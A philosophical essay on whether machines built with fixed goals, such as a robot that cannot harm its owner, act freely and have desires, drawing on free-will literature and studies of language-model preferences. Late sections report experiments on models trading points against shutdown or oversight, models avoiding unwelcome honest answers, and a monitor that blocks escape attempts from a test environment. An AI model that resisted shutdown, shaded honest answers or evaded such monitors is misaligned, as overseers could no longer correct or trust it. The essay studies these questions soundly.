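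Frankfurt took a similar view of designed people. In 1975 he distinguished a manipulator who continuously controls a person's states from one who gives a person a stable character and then leaves him alone. The first victim has no character of his own, but the second can be responsible if he identifies with the desires he acts on. Replying to Fischer in 2002, Frankfurt wrote that we are all shaped by circumstances beyond our control, and that it does not matter whether those circumstances are natural forces or another person's designs. So if the unwilling robot lacks free will on his account, it is because the robot has no attitude towards its concern for its owner, not because engineers installed that concern.

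Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, applies this kind of reasoning to machines. He imagines a device that can build a person to order, out of metal or flesh, with any desires the customer likes. One such person might enjoy clean, folded laundry as much as humans enjoy a good meal. Petersen thinks this desire could be the person's own, even though it was designed. He points out that breeders designed Labrador retrievers to enjoy fetching, yet anyone who has spent time with one can see that the dog itself wants to fetch and that fetching is part of a good life for it. Humans did not choose to want food either, and Petersen sees no reason why evolution could give a creature its own desires but an intelligent designer could not.

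Petersen supports this with a thought experiment. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection might produce humans born with a passion for mathematics or for helping others. The device could build a molecule-for-molecule copy of one of them today. If the evolved person is free and the copy is not, freedom depends on something that makes no difference to how either thinks or acts. Petersen suspects that people who accept this result are confusing design with brainwashing, which replaces desires a person already had.

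A critic could answer that origins can matter even between duplicates, since a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery. But a genuine note comes from an authorised source. Natural selection does not seem to have comparable authority over desires, and neither the evolved person nor the copy chose what they would love.

Petersen gives good grounds for saying that the unwilling robot's concern for its owner is not alien merely because somebody installed it, but he does not show that the robot holds this concern as freely as one of his artificial people holds a love of laundry. He assumes that his artificial people can reflect on their desires and might reason themselves out of them, just as Gandhi reasoned himself out of acting on his hunger. If one of them did lose its taste for laundry, he thinks it would be wrong to make it carry on. The unwilling robot cannot reason itself out of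 its concern for its owner.

### Operating a machine and programming one

Susan Wolf thinks that a person can deserve praise for a good act she could not avoid. But she thinks we could not rationally feel gratitude or resentment towards an android whose programmer decides its thoughts and choices from day to day or from moment to moment, even if it looks and behaves exactly like a human being. In her view, the android is only a vehicle for its programmer's plans, so we should take what she calls the objective attitude towards it, as a mechanic does towards a car.

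Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, a page of course notes, objects that someone who controls a machine from moment to moment is operating it, not programming it. Wolf's android is like the remotely operated vehicles that people send to the sea floor. Resenting the android can be reasonable, because the resentment is really towards the person acting through it. A programmer in the usual sense writes instructions, stores them in the machine and has nothing more to do with it. According to the notes, if an android programmed this way behaved just like a person, we would have no reason to treat it like a car.

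The distinction matches Frankfurt's. It also separates Pereboom's first two cases, especially in the 2001 version of Case 1, where neuroscientists produce each of Plum's mental states from moment to moment. Several compatibilists objected that this left Plum with no agency at all, and Pereboom later reduced the interference to a single press of a button. Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that direct manipulation defeats intentional agency because it makes another agent's activity part of the process that leads to the movement. If he is right, an operated android doesn't act at all.

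The unwilling robot's makers are not operating it when it meets its owner in the doorway. They may still be able to change its goals by sending it new software, but as long as they don't, they are like Frankfurt's Black, who stands ready to intervene and never does. We can therefore learn little about this robot from Wolf's verdict on her android.

The same course notes then argue that programmed machines are not agents either. In their example, Ted, a paranoid survivalist, rigs a gun with strings and pulleys so that it fires at anyone who opens his door. Later he builds a mobile robot that recognises his friends' faces and shoots everybody else, and it kills a substitute postman. We would put Ted in a secure hospital and scrap the robot, just as we would have scrapped the strings and pulleys. The notes conclude that a designed machine has only derived agency, which comes from its designer,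 whereas a true agent must have its own. Even if the machine learns from rewards, its agency derives from whoever hands them out.

The verdict about Ted's robot is right, but perhaps not because the robot has a designer. It matches faces against a list and has no idea what a postman is or what dying would mean to him. We would still scrap it if it had assembled itself in a junkyard, without a designer. Petersen raises another difficulty for the view that design rules out original purposes. On that view, if God had designed human beings, as many people believe, none of us would have purposes of our own. It would be odd if a discovery about the origin of our species could show that nobody had ever been an agent.

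### Requiring the right history

Mele's best-known example of manipulation involves two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she has come to value many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to work more, so he hires brainwashers who secretly erase her values and give her Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are now alike in every relevant respect. If he is right, an account like Frankfurt's, which depends only on how a person's desires fit together now, is incomplete.

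Unlike Beth, the robot never had other values for its makers to erase, but Mele has a principle that covers it. He calls an attitude unsheddable if the person who has it cannot voluntarily do anything that would enable her to get rid of it or greatly weaken it. He says she does not have such an attitude authentically if she was compelled to have it and did not arrange the compulsion herself. Suppose a devil creates an agent with unsheddable values. The agent had no prior control over its mind for the devil to bypass, but Mele still counts the values as compelled.

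In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä use this principle against machines. They note that critics usually say robots lack some capacity, such as consciousness or emotion, and engineers reply that they will add it to the next model. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore grant robots every capacity that moral agency might require, but argue that robots would still not be responsible, because engineers gave them those capacities and the goals that go with them. Learning would not change this, they argue, because a robot with no goals would do nothing and so would never learn. Somebody has to give it a first goal, such as maximising a reward, and that goal then guides everything it learns. The robot cannot get rid of that goal, so it is not responsible for actions rooted in it. Hakli and Mäkelä defend the same conclusion in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019).

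But babies also have desires they did not choose and cannot shed, such as those for food, warmth and company, and they would learn very little without them. Hakli and Mäkelä expect this objection and answer that autonomy depends on the kind of process that formed an agent's character, not on whether outside factors determined it. They also say, following Mele, that a compulsion need not come from an agent. Evolution could then compel a baby just as engineers compel a robot, and Hakli and Mäkelä do not explain why one kind of process undermines autonomy and the other does not.

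They contrast the robot with a soldier's son who takes on his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years the bloodshed begins to trouble him, and he gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could do the same. But the mercenary did not discard all his attitudes at once. He questioned most of them because of a discomfort he had not chosen. A robot with several goals might change similarly, by using some of them to criticise others.

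Their argument is more convincing about the unwilling robot than about robots in general. Mele stipulates that any unsheddable values Ernie has don't motivate his actions. The unwilling robot can't shed the concern for its owner that its makers installed, and that concern is the reason it goes round by the hall. So it fails a condition that Ernie meets. But Frankfurt's loving parents seem to fail it too, and if their love is still their own, then a concern can be one's own even if it is unsheddable and unchosen.

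Fischer and Ravizza require a different sort of history, in which agents make the processes behind their actions their own by taking responsibility for them. To do this, an agent must see that its choices affect the world, accept that others may fairly praise or blame it for them, and base this view of itself on evidence in an appropriate way. Children usually acquire the view from parents who treat them as answerable for what they do. According to Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer uses this requirement to separate the first two cases. In Case 1 the process that makes Plum decide is not his own, but in Case 2 the design is confined to the beginning of his life, and he can be responsible.

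Fischer and Ravizza's account suits a machine with no earlier character, because what it requires can happen after the design is finished. The makers could not meet the requirement by installing the belief "I am answerable for what I do", because the robot's belief would not then be based on evidence. But a robot might learn from living with people that its movements can hurt them and that they hold it to account. It is less clear what would show that they were right to hold it to account. A child whose parents scold her for breaking a cup is on her way to becoming a responsible person, but an owner who scolds his robot may be wrong to treat it as answerable.

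In *How a non-conscious robot could be an agent*, Søvik (2022) argues that robots could become free over time. On his view, humans start life unfree, driven by innate desires and random choices. They remember the results, these memories influence later choices, and a self gradually forms that helps cause its own further development. Søvik, a libertarian, thinks this process leads to freedom only if it is not deterministic. He replies to Hakli and Mäkelä that a robot could go through the same process. He thinks we should blame the designer for what the robot does at first, and the robot itself once it has changed enough through its own learning.

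This kind of learning, like Kane's self-forming choices, might make the robot free in other matters but not in its restraint, because learning cannot change its concern for its owner. Søvik himself observes that a machine would have no motive to change a rule that already overrides everything else it does, and he says the same about people and their most basic motives, such as wanting what feels good. But a person with such motives still has to discover what is worth doing, whereas the robot's makers decided in advance that it would never harm its owner.

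### Interference with abilities that are already there

A dispositional account of ability is another way to distinguish Pereboom's cases. Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, argues that the neuroscientists in Case 1 mask Plum's ability to decide on the basis of reasons, much as packing masks the fragility of a glass. Masks often excuse people. We don't blame a paramedic who has been handcuffed to a streetlight for failing to save a dying man nearby, although the paramedic still has the skill. We would blame the paramedic if he had handcuffed himself so that the man would die.

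Turyn argues that Plum's ability to make a decision can be masked even though he does make one, because interference can block an ability and still produce the same result. A skilled golfer putts, a gust of wind knocks the ball off course, and a jet from a sprinkler knocks it back into the hole. The golfer has the ability to sink the putt and the ball goes in, but not simply because of his skill. Similarly, the button reduces the part that Plum's own reasoning plays in his decision. Turyn allows masks to come in degrees, so Plum may still be partly to blame.

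On this view, determinism does not mask anything. If it did, then whenever a fragile glass survived a fall, we would have to say that the past and the laws of nature had masked its fragility. Ordinary people in a deterministic world therefore keep their abilities intact. So does Plum in Case 2, as long as he reasons like anyone else, and Turyn accepts that Plum is responsible for the killing.

Turyn's account implies something similar about the unwilling robot. An engineer who strengthened its concern by radio as it reached the doorway would be masking its ability to weigh reasons, but a concern present when the makers first switched it on does not interfere with anything. This assumes that we can identify the robot's own reasoning. Suppose the makers finish planning software that would make the robot push through the doorway, then, on the last day, add a module that ranks every harmful route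 last. One engineer might call the module part of the robot's reasoning, and another might say that it interferes with reasoning that was already complete. Before the robot has made any decisions, there may be no fact about which of them is right. There is such a fact about Plum in Case 1, because he had a settled way of thinking before anyone pressed the button.

Kokko (2025), in *Free Will, Reasons-Responsiveness and Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a way to distinguish an agent's motives from limits on it without appealing to their history. An addiction limits a person because it can make her act against what she has most reason to do, given all her interests. A firm moral conviction may also override many of her interests, but acting on it is her own choice because she judges that following it is best overall. At teatime, the robot's concern not to harm its owner works like a conviction,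 since the robot has most reason to go round by the hall, given everything it wants, including prompt tea. But if the robot also wants children to be safe, and the concern stops it from touching its owner even when he attacks a child, however much the child's safety matters to it, then the concern is working more like an addiction.

This test suits a machine with no earlier character better than Mele's principle or Turyn's masks do. It also explains why the same installed goal could be the robot's own on one occasion and a constraint on another. Its weakness is that the makers also chose the robot's other goals. They could remove the conflict by giving the robot no interest in children, and it would then pass the test because it cared about less. Kokko accepts something close to this for a system with only one goal. Such a system could count as free from its own point of view, if it had a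 point of view, because it has no other goal to conflict with the first.

### Whether good intentions help

Pereboom's neuroscientists want a murder, while the robot's makers want to keep its owner safe. If Fischer is right that the intentions of John and Mary, or of Diana, have no bearing on whether Ernie is responsible, then the makers' good intentions should not affect whether the robot is free. Some compatibilists disagree with Fischer about Diana. They think Ernie is unfree because she intended his act and brought it about, which nobody does for ordinary people. But on their view a kind intention would undermine the robot's freedom as much as a cruel one, since its makers also planned its conduct and got what they wanted.

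Philosophers have had a similar dispute about whether to make people more moral with drugs or genetic changes. John Harris criticised such proposals in 2011, taking his theme from *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made human beings able to stand but free to fall. Harris thinks there is no virtue in doing what one cannot avoid doing. He also argues that the traits that lead people to do wrong are often the ones they need to do right, so a treatment that made people unable to do wrong might also make them unable to do right.

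Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu replied in 2012 that such treatments would make people more like those who are already kind and fair, and nobody thinks kind people are less free than others. They then imagined something more drastic, the God Machine, a computer that can read and change everyone's thoughts. It ignores small lies and petty cheating, but if someone is about to commit a murder, it alters his intention, and he believes he has changed his mind. Most people never give it reason to act, so by Frankfurt's reasoning their good behaviour is still their own. Persson and Savulescu accept that the machine would take away the freedom to do terrible things, but they think preventing those things could be worth the loss.

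The God Machine manipulates a would-be murderer much as the neuroscientists manipulate Plum in Case 1, except that its purpose is good. Few people would give the would-be murderer credit for sparing his victim. The good purpose may justify the interference, but it does not make the change of mind his own.

The unwilling robot is more like someone who has had one of the treatments that Harris opposes, because its concern shapes all its choices rather than correcting a bad one at the last moment. A person who takes the drug already has a character, and perhaps convictions she would have wanted to keep, but the robot had neither, so in that respect it is better placed. Petersen argues similarly that choosing a designed person's desires wrongs nobody, because there is nobody to wrong before the person has any desires. He considers the objection that the robot's body existed first and could have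 had a different program. He replies that dismantling the body before anyone had programmed it would then also harm a robot, which he finds absurd.

Arguments for praising people who could not have done wrong, such as Wolf's swimmer, count against Harris's claim about virtue. His claim about traits is harder to answer, because the concern that stops the robot from breaking its owner's arm also stops it from saving a child the owner is attacking. Makers with equally good intentions could disagree about whether other concerns should ever override that one, but the robot could act on everything it cared about only if they sometimes could.

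## Whether programmed systems have desires at all

Whether the unwilling robot's concern for its owner is its own matters only if that concern is a desire. The looser standard of agency requires an agent to be able to do some things and to want to do some of them. If the robot wants nothing, it fails that standard for making tea as well as for breaking arms. If action requires desire, it would also perform no actions at all.

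Philosophers disagree about what wanting involves, so the same machine can pass one test for desire and fail another. Three machines serve as examples here. A thermostat turns on the heating whenever the room falls below 20 degrees. The unwilling robot ranks its options by fixed rules that engineers wrote. The third machine has the same body as the unwilling robot, but a language model controls where it goes. A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of writing to predict what text comes next, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions. Given a description of the kitchen, the model produces a plan such as "go round by the hall so that nobody gets hurt", which the motors carry out.

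| Test for a desire | Thermostat | Unwilling robot | Robot run by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional: a represented goal guides behaviour | No | Yes | Depends on what happens inside the model |
| Predictive: assuming a desire helps to predict behaviour | No, a simple rule does as well | Yes, if it protects its owner in varied ways | Yes, but it is unclear which desire to assume |
| Felt: the system feels attraction or aversion | Almost certainly not | Probably not | Probably not, but this is hard to check |
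| Biological: the system maintains itself and has something at stake | No | No | No |

### What each test asks for

The functional test fits the definition of a desire as a state that represents a goal and moves its holder towards it. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung makes the test more exact by distinguishing goal-directed from habitual control. Under goal-directed control, a system represents how valuable different outcomes are and, separately, which actions lead to them, and it uses both to choose. Under habitual control, it has only learned which actions tend to work in which situations. The unwilling robot has goal-directed control. If its owner put on a steel sleeve that could absorb the impact, it would push through without new instructions, because it would no longer expect a shove to hurt him. The thermostat does not represent what its actions lead to. If an electrician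 wired it to the air conditioner by mistake, it would keep cooling a cold room.

The predictive test comes from Daniel Dennett. As List quotes him, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is an intentional system. Taking that stance means treating something as having beliefs and desires. Dung applies the test to everyday objects. A table never moves, so there is nothing to predict. A pocket calculator does sums, but saying that it wants the right answer doesn't help predict what it will display. But an opponent can often anticipate a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to capture her queen. The thermostat fails the test because, as List pointed out, a mechanical description of it works just as well.

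Dung thinks the best way to predict a sufficiently complex language model is to assume that it has the goal of predicting text accurately. If this were the third robot's only goal, its remark about nobody getting hurt would not express concern for anyone. But someone watching the robot in the kitchen would probably predict what it does better by assuming that it wants to deliver tea safely than by working out which words are most likely to come next. The test does not show which of these goals the robot has, or whether it has both.

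Many people would object that both tests leave out what wanting feels like. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) see little reason to deny that a robotic vacuum cleaner is an agent of a limited kind if it learns a map of the room and starts itself up to check for dust. They rank a motion-sensitive light switch much lower because it only gives a fixed response to a stimulus. But they hold that chatbots lack consciousness and affect, so a chatbot that seems supportive is only simulating support in a shallow way. If desires must be felt, a machine could be an agent in their sense without having any desires.

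The felt test also raises problems when applied to people. A woman who wants her daughter to finish university still wants this while asleep. A defender could say that she only needs to be disposed to feel something when she thinks about it, but then the feeling is only one sign of the desire among others, such as paying the fees. It is also hard to tell what anyone else feels. *Do others mind?* (2021) objects for this reason to accounts of moral agency that require inner states, and proposes a functional account instead. The objection shows that the felt test is hard to apply, but not that it is wrong.

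The biological test is whether anything matters to the system itself. *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Longin 2020) sets out three conditions for agency from Barandiaran and colleagues, who count bacteria as agents. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, without relying on an observer to draw the line. It must actively regulate its exchanges with those surroundings. And it must do so according to norms of its own, so that an exchange can go well or badly for it. A bacterium dies if it finds no food, but a thermostat isn't harmed if the room stays cold. Similarly, Farnsworth argues in a 2017 paper, which List quotes, that present-day robots lack free will mainly because they are not "Kantian wholes", meaning roughly organisms whose parts produce and maintain one another.

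Longin argues that AI systems meet all three conditions, and that they meet the condition about norms trivially because engineers program them to pursue goals. But such programming is not enough, since on his own description the norms must come from the system itself. A robot that returned to its charging stand whenever its battery ran low would come closer to meeting the condition. However, its owner could recharge it after a month without power and it would work again, whereas a bacterium that runs out of energy dies and cannot be restarted.

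The biological test seems a poor test for desire, even if it is right about agency. A mother who wants her child's arm to stay unbroken does not want this in order to stay alive herself, and people want good things for strangers who will outlive them. Living things may have come to want things because they had something at stake, but we cannot use this to identify which of their states are desires. If the robot's makers arranged for it to lose power whenever its owner got hurt, it would have a stake in his safety. Its concern for him would then look more selfish, but no more like a desire.

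### Following a rule and wanting something

A machine that passes the functional test need not want everything its design makes it do. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, distinguishes basic agency, which is pursuing goals based on representations, from principled agency, which is doing so within rules. His example of basic agency is Philip Pettit's simple robot, which searches a room for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. Athletes show principled agency when they try to score without breaking the rules. A footballer who keeps her hands off the ball wants to score, but she need not care about avoiding handball for its own sake.

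Similarly, a robot might want to deliver tea and follow a rule against breaking arms, without wanting its owner to be unhurt. It would go round by the hall like the unwilling robot. But if a shelf were about to fall on the owner, the rule would give it no reason to stop and help, because the shelf would break his arm, not the robot. The unwilling robot would try to catch the shelf, because its goal is for him to stay unhurt. If the makers restrained a robot only with a rule about its own movements, it might still have desires, but its restraint would not come from one of them.

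Nyholm thinks automated cars have basic agency, because they head for a destination, and principled agency, because they obey traffic rules. He calls this agency supervised and deferential, because a passenger can take over or an engineer can change the software. The cars lack what he calls responsible agency, which requires being able to understand criticism and either answer it or change one's behavior.

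Nyholm also denies that such machines act independently. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own, because the game was her idea. A child who rakes leaves because a parent told her to, and whose parent checks the result, is collaborating, even if she does most of the work. Nyholm thinks automated cars and military robots are like the second child, because humans set their goals and supervise them. In the kitchen, the owner sets the goal of making tea and the makers determine how the robot may pursue it, so we should hold those people responsible when something goes wrong. He makes an exception for a robot that spontaneously appeared on a battlefield, since nobody would have sent it.

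None of this shows that machines have no desires. The child with the rake has some, perhaps to please her father or to get back to her toys, and they help explain why she goes on raking. If she had none, it would be odd to call her a collaborator, just as it would be odd to call the rake one. So Nyholm's description fits a robot with desires better than one without them, which would be more like a tool. He can hold the humans responsible in either case.

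### The case that machines want nothing

A stricter view denies that machines have the mental states that agency requires. Swanepoel argued in 2021 that agents are things that can act with intent, and that intent requires mental states such as beliefs and desires. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), van Lier and Muñoz-Gil object that this excludes most animals as well as machines. But Swanepoel's standard excludes most animals only if they have no beliefs or desires. Someone who thinks a hungry dog wants its dinner can accept the standard and still count the dog as an agent. Likewise, the standard excludes robots only if none of a robot's internal states is a mental state.

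Longin describes an argument that a machine's representations may get their meaning from its developers, just as a map represents a city only because people make it and read it that way. He thinks Davidson's account of action requires representations that arise within the agent, so on that account no existing machine acts. But the comparison is less convincing for a robot that uses its own map to move around. When it fetches tea, nobody else reads its map of the kitchen, and if the map shows the door in the wrong place, the robot walks into the wall.

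According to Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, the Stockholm University philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi made a different argument at a symposium in Montreal in May 2026, that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. In her view they are statistical systems that reproduce patterns in human language, and behaving like an agent does not show that they have the capacities behind an agent's behaviour. This is a good reason to distrust what models write about themselves. People have written many sentences about not wanting to hurt anyone, so a program that learned from those sentences could write more without having that desire. The argument is weaker against the unwilling robot, because its engineers can find its goal in the software and check that changing the goal changes the robot's route.

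In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that even a bacterium continually adjusts itself to its surroundings in order to survive, whereas current AI systems only appear to have goals, because they work within objectives that their designers set in advance. They compare these systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing and who cannot criticise those values. But such people still have desires. A woman whose parents taught her that only sons matter may desperately want a son. If the comparison is good, it suggests that machines do have desires, though not desires of their own.

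Other speakers in Montreal also emphasised where goals come from. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre contrasted agents that pursue their own ends with AI systems whose goals somebody assigned, and Marion Korosec-Serfaty argued that artefacts get their purposes from an external source while natural beings have an internal one. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans, who are also shaped by biology and socialisation. His warning seems right, at least about desire. If an advertisement makes someone want a new car, she really does want it, even though an agency planned the effect.

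### The case that some of them want something

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that systems called language agents have beliefs and desires on a wide range of philosophical accounts. A language agent stores its observations, goals and plans as sentences, and uses a language model to decide how to act on them. Jerry Fodor held that a psychological theory is about beliefs and desires if the states it describes have content, cause behaviour and largely follow the patterns that common sense expects. A language agent's stored sentences seem to meet these conditions. Fodor also thought that minds use a language of thought, and *AI Wellbeing* points out that a language agent has one, namely English.

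The third robot could work this way. Its memory might contain the sentence "The owner should stay unhurt", which the model would read before making each plan. Engineers could delete the sentence and see whether the robot began to plan routes through people. If it did, the sentence would have been functioning as a desire, which would partly answer Hattiangadi. If the robot still avoided people, its behavior would have some other source, perhaps the model's training.

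*AI Wellbeing* acknowledges that psychofunctionalists may deny that language agents have desires. They define a desire by the detailed role that scientific psychology finds it plays in creatures like us, and a language agent may be too different internally for any of its states to play that role. A less demanding version of functionalism, which defines desire by what everyone knows about wanting, does not have this problem.

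Dung doubts that one test could capture everything that matters about agency, so he proposes five dimensions. Besides goal-directedness, they are:

- **Autonomy:** starting to act without someone else's prompting and, at a higher level, relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge.
- **Efficacy:** affecting the world without help.
- **Planning:** making decisions that depend on one another over time, using a learned sense of what leads to what.
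- **Intentionality:** acting for reasons.

The unwilling robot does well on goal-directedness and efficacy. It does badly on autonomy, because its most important goal is built in and it makes tea only when its owner asks. If engineers wrote its knowledge of means and ends by hand, it does not count as planning either. Dung suggests that having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons, and to endorse or revise them, is enough for intentionality, but he leaves open whether there are other ways to achieve it. The unwilling robot cannot reflect on its reasons in this way. The robot run by a language model is almost the opposite. It has learned most of what it knows and can discuss its reasons at length, but whether those reasons guide its actions is uncertain.

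Sebo divides agency into three levels. Minimal agency requires goal-directed behaviour and adaptation to an environment, intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the ability to revise these in light of reasons. On this scheme, a robot that wanted nothing might still be a minimal agent. Dominic Martin, another speaker in Montreal, set a fairly low threshold for agency in general. He required an agent to represent the world, have goals or preferences, and act on both. Barandiaran said at the same meeting that contemporary AI might be intelligence without agency. These speakers disagreed more about what agency is than about what machines can do.

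The functional test seems the most relevant to whether the robot meets the looser standard of agency. On Davidson's account, a desire helps to cause and explain what someone does, and the unwilling robot's goals do this. If it feels nothing, frustrating its goals may not be bad for it, but that concerns its welfare, not whether it acts. The robot therefore probably does want to bring the tea, in the sense this standard requires.

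### Whether language models have stable preferences

Engineers can read the unwilling robot's goals in its software, but nobody wrote a list of goals for a language model, so researchers have to infer its preferences from its choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from ten companies and made them begin the tasks they chose, instead of only asking which they would like.

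In one experiment, each model chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order or converting numbers to Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues. The models usually chose the short version more often when the task was tedious, even when both kinds of task required the same amount of text. This difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, each model compared 900 pairs of questions. All 20 models tended to avoid making ethical judgements, recommending products and answering questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Nearly all preferred questions that invited the kind of abstract reflection that models write when they can write anything. Typically, a model would choose its favourite kind of question over its least favourite 97% of the time.

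Wang and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. For the questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67). But some models strongly favoured whichever option appeared in a particular position. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions and −0.25 for a set of professional tasks, and the second figure was too weak to distinguish from chance.

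Wang and colleagues argue that these choices have real consequences because the model must do the task it picks. That is true only if it matters to the model which task it does. A person avoids sorting 160 words because sorting is dull, but a model might avoid it because it has learned from human writing that people avoid dull work. Wang and colleagues could not trace the preferences to a stage of training because they had no access to earlier versions of the models. On the functional test, a preference that came from imitating people could still be real if it guided what the model did.

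A preference should also survive a change of wording that leaves the options the same. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options, reversing the order of the options, changing their labels from "a" and "b" to "x" and "y", and setting the choice in eight scenarios. Most models were almost perfectly consistent across labels at some time horizons, but several families were less consistent at others. Changing the scenario shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and hardly affected other models.

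*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found similar differences in how much models would pay for features of a hotel room. When the researchers reworded the questions, the estimates for Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed close together, while those for GPT-4o varied more. For some features, the estimates for Llama 3.3 70B included negative values, as if the model would pay to avoid those features.

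People are sensitive to wording too, so some inconsistency does not show that a model has no preferences. Inconsistency is stronger evidence against preferences when the choice changes with something irrelevant. It would make sense for a robot to treat its owner's arm differently if the owner was wearing armour. But if it spared the arm when the hall was first on its list of routes and broke it when the hall was second, we could not say that it cared about the arm.

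Another sign of a desire is willingness to give something up to satisfy it. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, had eight models play a game in which choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that number of points. In some versions, choosing 3 would also bring about something the model might want to avoid, such as shutdown, deletion or more human oversight, at a strength from 0 to 10. In another version, choosing 2 would earn the model free time. There were six kinds of consequence, and the researchers ran each of the 48 combinations of model and consequence 550 times. Only five combinations showed meaningfully coherent preferences, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off.

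This is weak evidence either way about whether the models wanted to avoid shutdown. Nobody was going to shut them down, the points had no use, and the instructions were to get as many points as possible. A model that always chose 3 might have been indifferent to shutdown, or might have been following instructions in what it took to be a game. An earlier study by Keeling and colleagues, which Mikaelson and colleagues extended, used a similar game with imaginary pain and pleasure. Claude 3.5 gave up points to avoid pain but not to gain pleasure.

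Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries or adopting different policies. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of each model's answers predicted its other answers with 94.4% accuracy on average. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

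Other models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake. Leaving out ties, they preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models writing the entries could do better, since the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when the instructions urged them to make an effort. They might have ignored the prizes because they didn't believe in them, but an imaginary prize did make a difference when winning would fund something plainly harmful. The judges then preferred the entry only 40.5% of the time to one written with no sponsor.

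Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices do not show that a model's preferences motivate it in other settings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also found a gap between models' answers and their behaviour. Preferences estimated from the answers did not reliably predict the models' choices in the last round of economic games, where no later moves could complicate the choice. The mismatch was most consistent for the money the model itself received. On the functional test, a ranking that appears only when someone asks for it is at best a weak case of desire. A household robot that always said it would rather its owner were safe, but took no more care when his safety depended on it, would not, on this test, want him to be safe.

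However, some preferences do have an effect inside the model. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of internal activity in each of two models that tracked which tasks the model preferred, even as its preferences changed with the situation. In one of the models, Gemma-3-27B, strengthening or weakening this pattern changed which task it chose. This is better evidence for the functional test than anything a model writes about itself, because it identifies a state that helps produce the choice.

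Gilg and colleagues also instructed the models to play different characters, including an evil one whose preferences tended to be the opposite of the usual assistant's. A pattern they had identified in the assistant still predicted and steered the choices of the other characters, even the evil one. The model therefore seems to use some of the same machinery for opposite preferences. The unwilling robot has one set of goals, so we know that the desire for its owner to stay unhurt belongs to the robot. If a robot run by a language model had that desire only while playing a helpful assistant, it would be less clear whether the desire belonged to the robot or only to the character.

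## What keeps actual machines from doing harm

Engineers restrain real machines in all three ways the household robots illustrate. They can add a device that stops a harmful movement, leave harmful options out of the planning software, or train a machine to consider such options and reject them. They can also combine these methods, so the same machine may resemble the blocked robot on one occasion and the unwilling robot on another.

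*Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023) starts from the medical principle of avoiding directly causing harm and applies it to healthcare robots. It argues that anyone who shares a task with a robot must reasonably believe that the robot will keep to the obligations she would have if she did the task herself. A nurse therefore may not hand a patient over to a robot with laxer standards than her own. This matters less when little can go wrong, as with a robot vacuum cleaner that might bump into someone's toe, than with a self-driving car that could run over someone's foot.

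The principle treats causing harm as worse than allowing it. It forbids killing one person to save five, and it sometimes permits standing by. The unwilling robot complies with the principle when it stands by as its owner attacks a child, and a robot that watched a shelf fall on its owner would comply too. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics is stricter because it also forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A robot could not obey both parts of that law if it could protect the child only by breaking the owner's arm.

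Designers also have to decide which harms count and make sure the robot can detect them. A robot that treated hurting its owner as the worst option would still break his arm if its vision system misclassified his sleeve as a curtain. Hutler and colleagues also doubt that robots can acquire morality as children do, by working out general principles from examples and gradually becoming responsible for themselves. Experiments on language models now test one part of this, whether a machine can generalize from examples.

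### Stopping the movement or leaving out the option

The simplest restraint is a weak body. If engineers cap the force and speed of a robot's joints low enough, it won't break anyone's bones even if its software commands a shove. This differs slightly from the blocked robot's cut-off device, which interferes with arms that are strong enough to do damage. A robot with permanently weak arms never had the general ability to break bones. However, it may also be too weak to lift a frail person out of a chair.

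Language models act through tools, such as a program that fetches web pages, and developers can stop a tool from running. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitoring program that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built to detect attempts to escape a test environment. When the program detects an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a human. By then the model has already selected the action, just as the blocked robot has already started towards the arm.

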